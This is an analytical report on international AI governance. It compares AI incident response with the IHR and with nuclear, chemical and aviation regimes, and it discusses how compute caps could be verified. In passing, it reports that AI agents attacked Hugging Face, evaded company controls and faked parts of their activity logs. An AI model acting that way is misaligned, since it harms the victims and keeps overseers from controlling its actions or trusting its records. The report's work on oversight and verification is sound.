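On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados, where he also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The summit's Bridgetown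 Call to Action mainly urges investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

A Secretary-General can ask states to negotiate but can't oblige them to. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the follow-up falls to his successor. The UN already has two relevant bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI. Guterres told the Security Council the next day that countries should build on them.

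### The IHR as a model for AI emergencies

Jon Truby, a law scholar at the National University of Singapore, makes the most explicit case for borrowing from the IHR. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, a TIME essay drawing on his research into disaster law, he argues that governments have worked on preventing AI disasters but neglected how to respond to them. He points to the IHR's system for declaring an emergency, and to treaties on nuclear accidents, emergency telecommunications and cybercrime. He thinks these show that agreed triggers, named coordinators and fast channels save time.

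Truby would call an event an AI emergency if it were exceptional, if AI had caused it through its development, use or failure, and if it threatened serious damage in several countries that no government could handle alone. This is close to the IHR's definition of a PHEIC. His plan has five parts:

- common triggers and a severity scale
- a global coordinator who can convene governments quickly
- compatible reporting systems, so that countries and companies can exchange essentials within minutes
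- authenticated communication by older means such as radio, in case people can't trust what they see online
- a list of containment measures, such as slowing risky AI services or running infrastructure by hand

Each country would also name an office that others can reach at any hour, much like a National IHR Focal Point.

The essay's best idea is that the rules should apply even when officials only suspect that AI is involved. The IHR similarly cover events of unknown cause, and without that provision the Wuhan cluster would have fallen outside them until someone identified the virus. The essay is weakest on reporting. Truby wants information shared within minutes but does not explain why a government or company would share information that embarrasses it. In the health cases, declaring an emergency was rarely the hard part. WHO declared one over Ebola two days after the DRC announced its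 outbreak, but the virus had already been spreading for about two months.

He also wants to use existing UN machinery and opposes a "new global super agency", whereas the September call raises the possibility of a new institution. He is probably right that governments could agree on contact points and alerts without a new institution. But WHO can judge an outbreak because it has epidemiologists and a laboratory network, and no UN body has comparable expertise in frontier models.

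*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) offers something like the IHR's decision instrument. It applies eight criteria to an incident in sequence, including whether AI was a causal factor, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, and whether containing it needs international coordination. The possible outcomes are to escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. The main difference from the IHR, where any two "yes" answers require a country to notify the WHO, is that a single criterion can end the process. Under one criterion, incidents that existing regulation exempts are discarded, so an official who read California's exception for evaluations broadly could discard the Hugging Face breach at that step.

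*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is closer to the SPAR and JEE, because it grades countries on their capacity to oversee AI and respond to incidents. To reach the top tier for oversight, a country needs registration, disclosure, logging, auditing and a way of responding to anomalies. For incident response, the scheme grades countries on whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have arrangements to coordinate, and whether they have held exercises and handled real incidents since 2024. The criteria on exercises and real incidents are the valuable ones, because WHO's Ebola teams found in 2015 that many of the plans governments had reported could not be located.

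### Nuclear, chemical and aviation models

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, cite nuclear weapons and infectious disease as global risks that the world has managed to govern. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres instead compares AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, fields in which makers have to answer for their products.

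The nuclear field offers two different models, one of which deals with accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union acknowledged it only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires early notice of accidents that could affect other countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a common classification of AI risks modeled on the seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. A shared scale would help, but on the nuclear scale, the country where an event happens rates it. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then at 5, and a month after the accident at 7.

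The other nuclear model is safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare their material, and inspectors count it and look for discrepancies. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, largely at undeclared sites. Many states have since accepted a further protocol that lets the IAEA visit undeclared locations.

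Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, though it may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. No member is known to have demanded one since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments may fear that they would face a demand in return, or that they would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. States also hesitate to use the IHR's dispute procedure, so a power of inspection probably needs to belong to a standing body that uses it routinely.

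Aviation has the best answer to the fear of reporting. Under international rules, accident investigations are meant only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. The United States can also penalize a country that supervises its airlines badly, without going through a treaty court, by stopping those airlines from adding flights to the United States. The EU could similarly restrict AI developers' access to its market.

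Aviation and health are the more useful precedents for incident reporting, because both depend on people volunteering bad news. A limit on how powerful an AI model anyone may train would be closer to arms control and would need something like nuclear safeguards.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could make governments accept such rules, and recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks in advance. The history of the IHR gives this some support. The Health Assembly had asked for a revision in 1995, so work was under way when SARS struck, and the new rules followed two years after the epidemic. But COVID-19 was a far bigger crisis and led to only modest amendments, which suggests that governments may agree on very little even when a crisis gives them the opportunity to do more.

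### How to check a limit on training

The declarations signed so far contain little that anyone could strictly verify. Research on how to verify AI commitments mostly assumes a tougher agreement, such as a cap on the number of computing operations used to train a model. Computing is convenient to limit because large training runs use a lot of electricity and need many specialised chips, which few factories can make.

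The size of the cap determines how hard it is to check compliance. This table assumes a training run of 90 days on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. These figures are roughly those of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
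| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

An AI data centre that draws 450 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites, but one that draws 4.5 megawatts looks like any ordinary data centre. Newer chips do more computation per unit of power, so the secret site needed for a given amount of computation gets smaller every year.

Verification would start with each country declaring its advanced chips, the data centres that house them and the large training runs it has planned. On its own, this declaration would be a self-assessment, like the SPAR.

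The next step is accounting, in which inspectors compare the declared chips with factory output, customs records and sales, and ask about any that are missing. Chips are easier to count than uranium because each one can carry a serial number. However, small errors matter, because if a country has two million chips of the kind in the table and 1 percent go missing, those 20,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 145 days. Companies also sold huge numbers of chips before any register existed. China makes some of its own chips, so the count there would depend on access to Chinese factories.

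Inspectors could visit data centres to confirm that the chips are where the owner says they are. They could examine a random sample instead of every chip. If 1 percent of a site's chips have taken part in a forbidden run and hold a record of it, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). Inspecting declared sites would not reveal undeclared ones, as the IAEA learned in Iraq.

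Chips can also help prove their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. By late 2025 Nvidia had built location software for its customers, but installation was optional.

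Finding out what chips are computing is the hardest step. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method that works roughly like this:

1. From time to time, each chip stores a fingerprint of the model it is training, a short code that changes if the model's weights change.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
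3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which declared run produced each fingerprint, and inspectors repeat a short stretch of that run to see whether they get the same result.
5. A fingerprint that matches no declared run is evidence of a hidden one.

The method needs chips that their owner can't tamper with. It also needs a computer that both sides trust, where inspectors can repeat part of a run without taking a company's most valuable secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) were fairly optimistic that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks, some built into chips, some using separate devices attached to them and some relying on people. But they found that much of this technology had yet to be built or stress-tested.

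Whistleblowers could help verify AI commitments. An engineer knows whether a company has run an undeclared project and can explain its purpose, which a satellite image can't show. In Wuhan, news of the pneumonia cluster got out through leaked notices and doctors' messages, and the police reprimanded one of those doctors. A reporting channel run by an employee's own government will not help much if that government is breaking the agreement, so an international body would need to receive reports directly and offer whistleblowers protection abroad.

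### What works without consent

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by how much access they need from the country under suspicion. The following table shows how much access each of the steps above would need.

| Method | Needs the inspected party's goodwill? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Yes | Ready |
| Satellite images and power use | No | Ready for large sites, weak for small ones |
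| Sales, customs and financial records | Mostly no, but chipmakers and exporters must cooperate | Partly ready, with gaps for smuggled and home-made chips |
| Data centre inspections | Yes, each time or by prior treaty | Counting is ready, but no agreed procedure protects secrets |
| Location checks | Yes, until chips have a feature that owners can't switch off | Early use |
| Checks on what chips compute | Yes, to install them | Not ready for use between rivals |
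| Whistleblowers | No, but a repressive state can deter them | Ready where the law protects them |

The methods that work without consent can show that a large data centre exists but not what it is used for. WHO is in a similar position when it learns of an outbreak from a newspaper. A body with only these methods and a right to ask questions and publish the answers would match most of WHO's powers under Articles 9 and 10.

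None of the hardware methods would have revealed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents ran on computers that the company was entitled to use, so counting its chips would have revealed nothing wrong. A regime could verify a cap on training quite well and still miss the dangerous incidents that the Paris Call is meant to get governments to share. Checking compliance with a duty to report incidents requires access to logs, people willing to talk, or victims who notice.

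### Where the comparison with health holds

AI rules and the IHR both rely on self-reporting, so the party that must disclose an event is also the first to judge whether it is serious enough to report. Compliance would be easier if someone else made that first judgment.

Sovereignty makes compliance harder to check in both fields. An international AI agency could not enter a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia without permission from the US or Chinese government, just as WHO needed China's permission to work in Wuhan. It would have to rely on national regulators, which can order companies to open their records.

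Countries and AI companies can both be hurt by what they disclose, which discourages honest reporting. Other countries imposed travel bans on South Africa after it reported Omicron, and California's suit against OpenAI draws on the company's own publications.

A major power can also withdraw. The United States has left WHO, but 195 other states still exchange information about outbreaks under the IHR. Losing a major power would damage compliance more in AI than in health, even though the remaining members could set conditions for companies that want to sell to them, as the EU does. Outbreaks can start anywhere, so a health system without one large country still covers most of the danger, while an AI agreement without the United States or China would miss many of the most capable models.

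### Where health and AI differ

The small number of frontier developers makes compliance easier. WHO deals with 196 governments, some of which are at war or can't pay for a laboratory. Lack of money was the best-supported reason for missed IHR deadlines, but it hardly applies to companies that spend billions on computing. A few inspectors could get to know every major developer well. This advantage may not last, because more organisations will be able to train dangerous models as training costs fall, and people can copy and modify models whose weights are public.

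Compliance with AI commitments is harder to check than compliance with the health regulations because the evidence is in companies' private logs. An outbreak fills hospitals and crosses borders, and a foreign laboratory can sequence the virus from a single traveller. An AI agent that evades a company's controls may leave no trace outside the company's servers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also faked parts of their activity logs. However, an investigator with full access to logs can often reconstruct events minute by minute, which will never be possible for the first weeks of COVID-19.

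Military rivalry makes compliance harder too. Governments see advanced AI as a source of military power, and inspectors who check a data centre for forbidden training might learn about weapons or intelligence work. Health has a milder version of this problem, since laboratories that study dangerous microbes can have military links. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspections might expose defence and commercial secrets. But rivals have a strong motive to watch each other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect missile sites, and each spent heavily on satellites that could observe the other without permission, far more than any country spends on finding its neighbours' outbreaks.

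The most important difference from the International Health Regulations may be that AI developers gain from the hazardous activity itself, which makes compliance much harder. No government wants an outbreak. It may want to hide one, but it also wants the outbreak to end, so its interests partly match those of its neighbours. AI developers are trying to build more capable models, and a company or country that secretly exceeds a cap on training gets a better one. In Downs and his colleagues' terms, such a cap is a deep commitment, for which the temptation to cheat is large and lasting. The four companies that weakened or dropped their pledges to pause did so before any treaty required them to give up anything. A duty to report incidents is shallower, because a developer can comply without falling behind.

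AI also changes much faster, which makes it harder to write rules that stay relevant. The 2005 revision of the IHR took ten years from the Assembly's request, and the 2024 amendments took effect more than three years after the United States first proposed changes. A cap of 10^26 operations could become nearly meaningless in that time if better methods let developers build the same model with a tenth of the computation. The IHR replaced a closed list of diseases with general questions so that it would cover new ones, and an AI agreement could do the same while letting experts revise the technical limits every few months. Speed can also help compliance. A company can put a new monitor on all its agents within days, whereas it took about three months to get enough Ebola laboratories running in the affected provinces of the DRC.
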